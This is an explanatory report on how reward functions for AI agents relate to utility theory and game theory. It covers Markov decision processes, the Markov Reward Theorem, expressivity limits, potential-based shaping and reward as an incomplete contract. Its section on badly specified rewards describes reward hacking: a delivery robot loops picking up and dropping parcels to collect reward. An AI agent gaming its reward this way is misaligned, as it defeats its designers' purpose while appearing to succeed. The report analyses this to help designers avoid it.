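# Game theory and utility theory in the specification of rewards for AI agents

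## Rewards, utilities and the parties to a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives an AI agent a number for each step it takes. Training or planning steers the agent towards behaviour that maximises the expected sum of these numbers, so the rule specifies numerically what the agent should pursue. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving such numbers. Two older theories are relevant to writing them. Utility theory, which economists use to study choice under risk, gives the conditions under which numbers can represent a person's preferences. Game theory studies situations in which each decision-maker's result depends on what the others do. It is relevant because a reward function usually involves more than one party, including the person who writes it, the machine that maximises it and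 the other people affected by its behaviour.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes it as a loop. At each time step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

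"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the probabilities of what happens next do not depend on anything earlier. The state must therefore include everything from the past that still makes a difference. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which specifies for each state either one action or the probabilities with which the agent chooses among several.

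Rewards arrive at different times, and the agent needs one total. The discount factor, γ, is a number usually between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The discounted total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite, and so would the sums for many worse policies. Adding rewards without discounting works when a task has a natural end, as a game of chess does. The return depends on chance in the environment and sometimes in the policy, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen.

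*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of how to calculate expected return. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives the only reward, 1, and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If V is the expected return from the middle cell, walking right gives V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because after a failed step the agent faces the same problem one step later. Solving gives V ≈ 0.98, and the same reasoning gives about 0.86 for the left-hand cell. The best policy is to walk right from both cells. Both values are below 1 because steps can fail and delayed rewards are discounted.

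### Preference, utility, reward and welfare

A person's preferences rank outcomes as better, worse or equally good, without assigning them numbers. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that, between two gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher expected number. It contains much more information than a ranking of sure outcomes, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states the conditions under which it exists.

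*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving example. A car can complete its trip safely (worth 10), stay parked (worth 0) or crash (worth −50). A style of driving that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it is better than staying parked. If a crash is worth −100 instead, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but the expected value of driving falls to −1 and the car should stay parked. The two options are equal when a crash is worth −90. Telling an engineer only that safe trips are best and crashes are worst therefore leaves out the number that determines how much risk the car takes.

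A reward is the signal the agent gets at one step. Muslimani and colleagues explain that a reward function and a discount factor together define preferences, ranking whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their return and gambles over trajectories by their expected return. The return, rather than any single reward, therefore serves as the utility. A braking manoeuvre may have a reward of −1 and still be part of the best trip. Two different reward functions can also produce the same ranking of trajectories.

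*Utility versus Reward function* adds that an agent receives rewards as it acts, whereas a utility function is defined over states of the world and nobody receives utility. The difference matters when something breaks. If a delivery robot's sensor jams in the position that registers a parcel, the robot keeps receiving reward while no parcel moves, but utility defined over parcels and addresses would not increase.

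A social welfare function combines the utilities of several people into a single number to maximise, which represents the welfare of the group. There are many such functions, and they can rank the same plans differently. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. Adding the utilities favours the first plan, while maximising the utility of the worse-off person favours the second. The two people's utility functions don't determine which rule to use. They also don't provide a common unit, since doubling all of one person's utilities leaves her choices unchanged but can change the sum.

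The literature often conflates these terms. For instance, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives each annotator (a person who judges a model's answers) a "reward function", which this report would call a utility, and defines utilitarian welfare as the expected reward across annotators. This is partly excusable, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a reward to people's judgements and train a model to maximise it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that the method assumes that preferences, rewards and costs converge. The book sees a conflict when many people's desires have to fit into a single function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that reward and utility functions at best approximate human preferences and create confusion about what exactly they represent. Keeping the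 four terms separate doesn't answer that objection, but it shows which step introduces an approximation.

### Who the parties are

The designer is the person or organisation that writes or trains the reward function, and the agent is the system that acts. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An affected party is anyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not they are a principal. One person may fill several of these roles. Someone who programs a cleaning robot for her own flat is its designer, its principal and an affected party. With a fleet of delivery robots, different people fill the roles. An engineer designs the reward, the delivery company is a principal, and the customer waiting for a parcel may be another. A neighbour who has to step off the pavement to avoid a robot is an affected party, perhaps one whom nobody consulted.

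*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) first considers an agent that pursues its own preferences, then the more common arrangement in which a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a signal. In the second case, the preferences concern what the designer observes, which can be more than the agent observes. For example, a customer's complaint may lower a robot's reward even though the robot cannot perceive complaints.

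The designer may also be working from someone else's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues describe the usual division of labour in applied projects, where a domain expert knows what good performance looks like but can't write a reward function, and an engineer can write one but has to infer what the expert wants. They propose a score for how well a reward function matches the expert's preferences. It compares how the two rank the same pairs of trajectories, and ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement). In their study, practitioners picked a reward function that trained a good policy 41% more often when they could see the score. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study had 11 participants and one test problem, but it is perhaps more telling that people who build such systems for a living needed the help.

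### Games, best responses and equilibrium

When several parties make choices, the result for each depends on what the others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff function, which gives that player's evaluation of every combination of strategies. The payoff is a utility and can cover anything the player cares about, including money and feelings of guilt. For an artificial agent, the payoff is normally the expected return under its reward function.

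Suppose two companies' robots share a loading bay, and each robot can keep to the queue or push in. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's. The payoffs are the ones Garrido-Merchán uses for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind.

| | B queues | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **A queues** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pushes in** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. If B queues, A gets 3 by queuing and 5 by pushing in. If B pushes in, A gets 0 by queuing and 1 by pushing in. Pushing in is therefore A's best response either way, and by symmetry it is also B's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one here is for both to push in, which gives each of them 1.

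An outcome is Pareto efficient when no one can do better without someone else doing worse. The equilibrium is not efficient, because both robots would do better if both queued. The other three cells are efficient, including the two in which one robot takes 5 and the other nothing, so efficiency does not guarantee fairness. Total payoff is 6 when both queue and 2 at the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks only for the agents to "reach equilibrium" has implicitly chosen the outcome worth 2.

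Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on one action. In matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so whichever sides they choose, one of them would do better by switching. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails at random with equal odds. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise in this way. If every other player's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best response is an optimal policy for that process. If the others are also learning, however, the process each agent faces keeps changing.

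### A badly specified reward

A single agent with a single designer can still go wrong. Take a delivery robot with γ = 0.9 whose designer pays +1 for each parcel it picks up. The designer has deliveries in mind, and an honest round takes five steps from one pick-up to the next. Counting from the first pick-up, that policy is worth

1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4.

The robot can also put the parcel down and pick it up again, which takes two steps:

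1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

The robot that never leaves the depot earns more than twice as much. It comes out ahead at any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because it is rewarded every two steps instead of every five. At γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are about 50 and 20.

In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and lose. Designers still reward intermediate steps because, as Muslimani and colleagues note, current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent rewards.

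Repairs to a reward function tend to move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the designer deducts 1 whenever the robot drops a parcel anywhere but at its address. The depot loop is now worth (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), about 0.5, which is less than the honest delivery round. But the robot can carry the parcel to the customer's door, where there is no penalty for dropping it, and repeat the loop there, which is worth about 5.3 from then on. The designer wants to reward the robot once per parcel, when it first arrives. Whether an arrival is the first depends on the past, so a Markov reward can express this only if the state records which parcels have already arrived.

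Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes it similarly, as exploiting flaws, ambiguities or shortcuts in a reward function, and credits the first formal definition to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is the reward the agent actually gets. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, one of which scores higher on the proxy while the other scores higher on the true reward. The parcel robot's rewards meet this definition if the true reward is 1 per completed delivery, because the loop then earns no true reward.

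Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no change in the choice of rooms raises the proxy and lowers the true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that, over all policies including randomising ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy would raise it and lower the true reward, but a given training run may not find that change.

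Later definitions are meant to identify when reward hacking has occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and counts it as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as any single step where the proxy reward far exceeds the true one. This second test would flag every pick-up by the parcel robot, even on a round without hacking, because the true reward comes only at the door. The comparison with a base policy fits the ordinary meaning of reward hacking better, though it needs a sensible base policy.

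The parcel robot had one designer with one purpose, and the reward could have expressed that purpose if the state had been better chosen. It is less clear which preferences a sum of per-step rewards can express, even for one person who knows what she wants. When the robot's behaviour affects several people, the designer must also decide what would make the reward fair to them. When several parties each have their own goals, a further question is what goes wrong if some of them misreport what they want, or if their agents meet at the loading bay.

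## When preferences can be written as a reward function

Reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can express a goal as a reward. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: whatever we mean by a goal or purpose, we can think of it as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on what a goal is. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes and identify the conditions under which a reward function can represent it. Four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern and guarantee that a utility function can represent the ranking. A fifth, about time, lets the designer split that utility into rewards for single steps.

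### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their utility theory in a 1940s book on game theory. It concerns a person's preferences between gambles, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a gamble in which that outcome has probability 1. The theory requires the preferences to satisfy four axioms.

*Completeness* means that, of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone offered an apple or a banana may like them equally, but completeness rules out her being unable to compare them.

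*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa. If she preferred cocoa to tea, a trader could keep swapping her drink for one she prefers, charging her a few pence each time, forever.

*Independence* means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better. Suppose she would rather visit her sister by train than by bus, and there is a 30% chance that her sister will cancel the visit, leaving her at home. That chance is the same whichever ticket she buys, so she should still buy the train ticket.

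*Continuity* means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For example, she may prefer a new restaurant to dinner at home, and dinner at home to food poisoning. She goes out if the risk of poisoning is tiny and stays in if it is large, and she is indifferent at some level of risk in between.

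The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The utility function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way equals a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b, just as temperatures in Fahrenheit equal 1.8 times those in Celsius plus 32.

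The usual proof builds utilities from break-even points. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and the break-even probability to every other outcome. In the previous section's driving example, a passenger might be indifferent between staying parked and taking a trip with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of a crash. Her utilities would then be 1 for the safe trip, 0.9 for staying parked and 0 for the crash. Multiplying these by 100 and subtracting 90 gives 10, 0 and −90, the values at which the two options were equal in that section.

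### From whole histories to single steps

For an agent, an outcome is a history, the full sequence of what it observed and did. Write h for a history, t for one further step, and h·t for the history with t added at the end. If the designer's preferences over gambles on histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

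r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty history, because the utilities of the histories in between cancel out. As Bowling and colleagues note, the reward hypothesis then holds with no further conditions.

However, this reward depends on the history h. The parcel robot's reward for first arrivals also depended on the history, but the state only had to record which parcels had arrived. An arbitrary utility function needs a separate number for every history, and an agent with ten possible steps at each moment has 10²⁰ histories of length 20. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward.

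A Markov reward needs a further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when a step t comes before a history. For every step t there has to be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the person is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

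Suppose t is a one-minute wait, A is a delivery, B is nothing, and γ(t) = 0.9, so the probabilities are about 53% and 47%. One gamble offers a 53% chance of waiting and then getting the delivery, and a 47% chance of nothing. The other offers a 53% chance of waiting and then getting nothing, and a 47% chance of an immediate delivery. The wait is equally likely in both, so its unpleasantness does not affect which is preferred. That leaves a 53% chance of a late delivery against a 47% chance of an immediate one. If someone is indifferent between these, they value the late delivery at 0.9 times the immediate one. This factor may depend on the step t, but it must be the same for every A and B.

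Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history has a utility of 0. The main step of the proof is short. Take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history, set the expected utilities of the two gambles equal, and multiply by 1 + γ(t). The result is u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step alone.

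The usual objectives of reinforcement learning are special cases. If γ(t) is 1 for every step t, the agent maximises a plain sum of rewards. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 at a step ends the task there, because later rewards don't count. The preferences determine which of these applies. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers r and γ from comparisons between gambles. It finds γ(t) by comparing a step t with the same step taken twice, since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t).

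### Rival axioms and variable discounting

The theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, but most applications fix it. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of reasonable-looking preferences that no fixed discount factor can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. With γ = 0.9, Pitis chooses rewards that match the values of the low path and of four routes that involve jumps. Under those rewards, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens for every fixed discount factor below 1.

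Pitis considers preferences over prospects, each a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Under "irrelevance of unrealizable actions", two policies that produce identical behaviour from a state are equally good in that state. Dynamic consistency requires that the plan someone prefers before taking an action is still the one she prefers just after it. Horizon continuity requires that, as n grows, following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching. Preferences that satisfy all these axioms can be written as a reward and a discount factor for each state and action. The discount factor may exceed 1 at some steps, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

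Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, there is still a reward function under which the best policy remains optimal and has the correct value. However, that reward function may rank the other policies incorrectly, which matters because an agent that never finds the best policy has to choose among the others.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from preferences over finite trajectories and adds one axiom at a time. The first is memorylessness, which means that how the agent reached a state must not affect which continuation is better. It yields a reward and a multiplier for each step. Additivity is stronger and yields a plain sum of rewards. It means, roughly, that the agent can optimise each unknown part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, since it allows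 only the start and end states to matter. Tennis and chess fit it because only the final result counts, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine.

| | What the person ranks | Added to the four axioms | Form of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | states paired with policies | three axioms | reward plus a discount factor that may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | trajectories | memorylessness | reward plus a positive multiplier |
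| | | additivity | sum of rewards |
| | | path-obliviousness | difference between the values of two states |
| Bowling and colleagues | histories of observations and actions | temporal γ-indifference | reward plus a discount factor from 0 to 1 |

The systems overlap a good deal. Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) may take any positive value, leaving aside steps that end a task. Memorylessness is probably the easiest version for a designer to check. She can ask whether she would ever want the agent to act differently in the same state depending on how it got there.

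### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from tasks instead of axioms. A designer has a task in mind and needs a reward that will get an agent to do it. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. In the standard version, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, maximize expected return. For each type of task, they prove that some environments have a task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate this as a result about any finite environment, which is more than the theorem proves.

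Their two main counterexamples each have two states and two actions. In the "steady state" case, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left-hand state, which keeps the agent there forever, and the first action in the right-hand state. No reward can rank this policy above one that differs only in the right-hand state, because the agent never gets there under either policy. According to Bowling and colleagues, the task violates an assumption rather than an axiom. The assumption is that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions also rules out the task. Adding information to the state doesn't help, because the two policies produce identical histories. This limitation is minor, because if the agent has any chance of ending up in the right-hand state, the policies produce different histories and a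 reward can rank one above the other.

In the more serious "entailment" case, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in the two states, but doesn't mind which action he takes in which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal, which Alice wanted to exclude. Reward functions fail in a similar way in Abel and colleagues' example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks.

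Entailment breaks temporal γ-indifference. Alice prefers whichever of the two actions Bob did not just take, so his last action reverses her preference about his next one. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a later preference or erase it, but cannot reverse it. A richer state solves this problem. If the state records which direction the robot took first, a Markov reward can penalise every later step in another direction.

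Adding to the state can make up for a failure of temporal γ-indifference, but not for a failure of completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity. This is because a richer state can at most record the whole history, and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history.

To find out how often no reward function can express a task, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The share was higher when acceptable policies could have different returns, as long as each had a higher return than every unacceptable policy. The failures aren't confined to contrived cases, though random sets may be a poor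 guide to what designers ask for.

Abel and colleagues also give a linear programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time but needs a full description of the environment. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who has checked a reward in one warehouse may therefore need to change it for the same task in another.

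**Constraints.** Many designers want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit, for instance to deliver as many parcels as possible while average noise stays below some level. Formally, the agent maximises the expected sum of a base reward, and the expected sum of a second reward must not fall below zero. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can break independence, using an environment in which the agent moves left (L) or right (R) twice. Suppose three of the possible histories have these totals:

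| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer prefers an even chance of RL or RR to LL for certain, because the gamble respects the limit and LL does not. The gamble's expected totals are 1 for the base reward and 0.5 for the second reward. The preference reverses when each option is mixed half and half with RR. The mixture containing the gamble has an expected base reward of 0.5. The mixture containing LL has an expected base reward of 5 and an expected second reward of exactly 0, so it respects the limit and is better.

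Because the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, quiet behaviour in one possible course of events can offset noisy behaviour in another. What the robot should do now therefore depends on events that could have happened but didn't. Adding information to the state can't remove this dependence, since a state records only what did happen. If the limit instead applies to each history separately, such as at most ten noisy minutes on any given day, and the designer is willing to set a finite penalty for breaking it, a reward function can express the preference using a running total of noisy minutes in the state.

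An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. Its designer penalizes variance, scoring each policy by its expected total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward.

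Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case, attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference, and conclude that a richer state overcomes it. They are right about the behaviour, because a state that includes the first payment allows a reward for choosing the opposite. But the penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1, yet an even chance of 1 or 2 scores only 0.75, which is worse than a certain 1. So although a reward on the richer state can produce the designer's preferred policy in this environment, no reward can reproduce her ranking of all gambles.

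Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise name independence as the axiom that excludes risk-sensitive goals, and cite the Allais paradox. Many people would rather have a million for certain than an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options in each choice share, which pays a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so independence forbids holding both preferences. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing stating a goal from how people behave in pursuing it. That distinction accounts for mistakes, but not for someone who has seen the conflict and stands by both choices.

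A utility that rises more and more slowly with the total can represent ordinary caution about money. It satisfies all four axioms, and including a running total in the state makes the reward Markov. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), whose work Abel and Ho discuss, add this kind of total to express goals such as keeping the return within a range.

A designer may regard some outcome as so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it. This preference violates the continuity axiom, which requires some probability of the bad outcome at which the risk and the benefit balance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if there is one such outcome and the other axioms hold, the reward has to be a pair of numbers. The agent compares policies on the first number, which tracks safety, and uses the second only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent on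 a grid gives up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer. When it starts from a point where the two sides are equally dangerous, it goes for the high reward.

If safety has absolute priority, a one-in-a-billion difference in crash risk outweighs any amount of time saved. If driving carries any risk and parking carries none, the car stays parked. Most designers who say that safety comes first probably don't mean this, and would do better with a very large penalty for crashes, which a single numerical reward can include.

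*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a designer can often merge several drives into one number, but argues that no scalar reward can represent a drive that only needs to be satisfied to a minimum level, such as keeping body temperature within survivable limits. This seems too strong. If every history that stays within the limits has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the resulting preferences satisfy all the axioms. But an agent with this utility function prefers a 99% chance of survival to a 98% chance. Expected utility can't represent the goal of someone who regards all chances above 95% as equally good.

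A single reward function can cover several objectives. A designer who can say how much delay she would accept for a given gain in a taxi's safety or energy efficiency can combine all three in one number. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura (2022) that rewards with several components can express more tasks than single-number rewards can, but they add that each of the extra tasks violates at least one of the axioms.

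### Different rewards, the same behaviour

When one reward function can represent a set of preferences, others can too. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language, whose meaning lies in the preferences they express. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no preference. Adding a constant to every reward is sure to preserve preferences only if all policies run for the same length of time. If the task never ends and γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy. In the three-cell corridor of the previous section, though, the episode ends when the agent reaches the right-hand cell. With the extra 1 per step, walking right from the middle is worth about 2.2 and walking left forever is worth 10, so the agent never finishes.

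A more useful freedom comes from potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Abel and colleagues distinguish two jobs that rewards do. They define the task, and they act as breadcrumbs that help the agent learn it. Shaping adds breadcrumbs without changing the task. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′ she adds

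γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward. Over a whole trajectory the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

All the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. If the task ends, the final state also needs a potential of 0. All policies that start from the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

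For the parcel robot, let Φ be 1 while it holds a parcel and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Picking up a parcel adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and putting it down adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. In the loop at the depot, the drop comes one step after the pick-up, so the discounted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. A round that delivers the parcel also adds 0. If the robot carries the parcel for two steps before delivering it, each of those steps adds −0.1, and the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0.

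The next table gives the value of both policies, counted from the first pick-up, under several rewards. The honest round takes five steps, with delivery on the fourth. The correct reward is 1 the first time a parcel arrives.

| Reward | Depot loop | Honest round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per pick-up | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 per pick-up, with shaping | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 per first arrival | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 per first arrival, plus 0.9 per pick-up | 4.7 | 4.0 |
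| 1 per first arrival, with shaping | 0 | 1.8 |

Shaping cannot fix a wrong base reward. If the designer rewards pick-ups, the loop of picking up and putting down the parcel outscores the intended round by exactly the same amount with or without shaping. Shaping does make it safe to add hints to a base reward that is already correct. A plain bonus of 0.9 per pick-up ruins a correct reward because the robot keeps the bonus when it puts the parcel down. With shaping, the robot loses the bonus at that point. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee when an expert names important states as subgoals, to avoid the bugs that hand-written bonuses can introduce.

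This freedom is compatible with the Markov Reward Theorem, in which the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, because the two results concern different preferences. Bowling and colleagues start from a ranking of all finite histories, including one that stops while the robot is still holding a parcel. Shaping changes the value of that unfinished history. It preserves the order of policies only when the task goes on for ever or ends in a state with a potential of 0.

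### Values that resist comparison

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to object to completeness, arguing that some things are not comparable at all. Happiness and justice may be incomparable virtues, and it is hard to name a common unit for measuring both a walk on the beach and breakfast. In Chang's example, a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A designer who writes a reward function has to reject incomparability from the outset, because the function gives every history a number and any two numbers are comparable.

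Completeness permits indifference, but someone who can't choose between two things doesn't necessarily consider them equal. Bowling and colleagues warn that indifference is not the same as having no preference. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law. Usually it doesn't, so she didn't consider the two careers equally good. Rewards with several components don't solve this problem, since Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity but keep completeness.

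Another possibility is to give up the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann did so in 1962 and obtained a utility function that works in one direction only. If a person prefers A to B, then A has the higher utility, but A can have the higher utility without being preferred. Abel and colleagues' partial orderings similarly let Alice leave some pairs of policies unranked, and a reward expresses her task if it respects the pairs she did rank. A reward function can therefore be faithful to incomplete preferences in the sense that it contradicts none of them.

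Completeness still adds something to Alice's preferences, though, because an agent that maximises expected return acts on every difference in return, including differences between options she never compared. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that there is usually more than one way to complete a partial set of preferences, and two completions that are equally faithful to Alice may lead Bob to behave quite differently. The best defence of completeness is practical. An agent that faces two options Alice never compared still has to do something, and any single deterministic policy can be made optimal by a reward that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This justifies making a choice, but it doesn't show that the choice reflects anyone's preference. Where values are incomparable, part of the reward function is the designer's own decision, and readers can't tell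 which part from the finished numbers.

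## The designer and the agent as players in a game

A designer whose preferences satisfy every axiom in the previous section still has to write the reward function, and she will usually leave something out. The agent then maximises what she wrote, which may conflict with what she wanted. Economists have long studied a similar conflict between people as the principal–agent problem, in which one person delegates work to another who has different aims and information. AI researchers have borrowed from that work by treating the reward function as a contract with gaps, as a payment rule to which the agent responds, and as evidence about a goal the agent does not know.

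### The reward as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Hardly any contract does this, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions are incomplete in the same way. One of their examples is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The order makes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, although both parties would expect one.

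In both employment contracts and reward design, the principal moves first by writing the terms, before anyone knows what will happen. The worker or AI agent then acts in whatever situation arises, and the terms determine the payoff. Contracts and rewards also have gaps for similar reasons. People cannot foresee everything, and drafting takes time. Just as a contract cannot depend on facts that no court could verify, a reward cannot depend on qualities that engineers don't know how to measure, such as how considerately a car treats other drivers. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties to a contract expect to renegotiate once they know more, and designers expect to revise a reward after testing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from the premise that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

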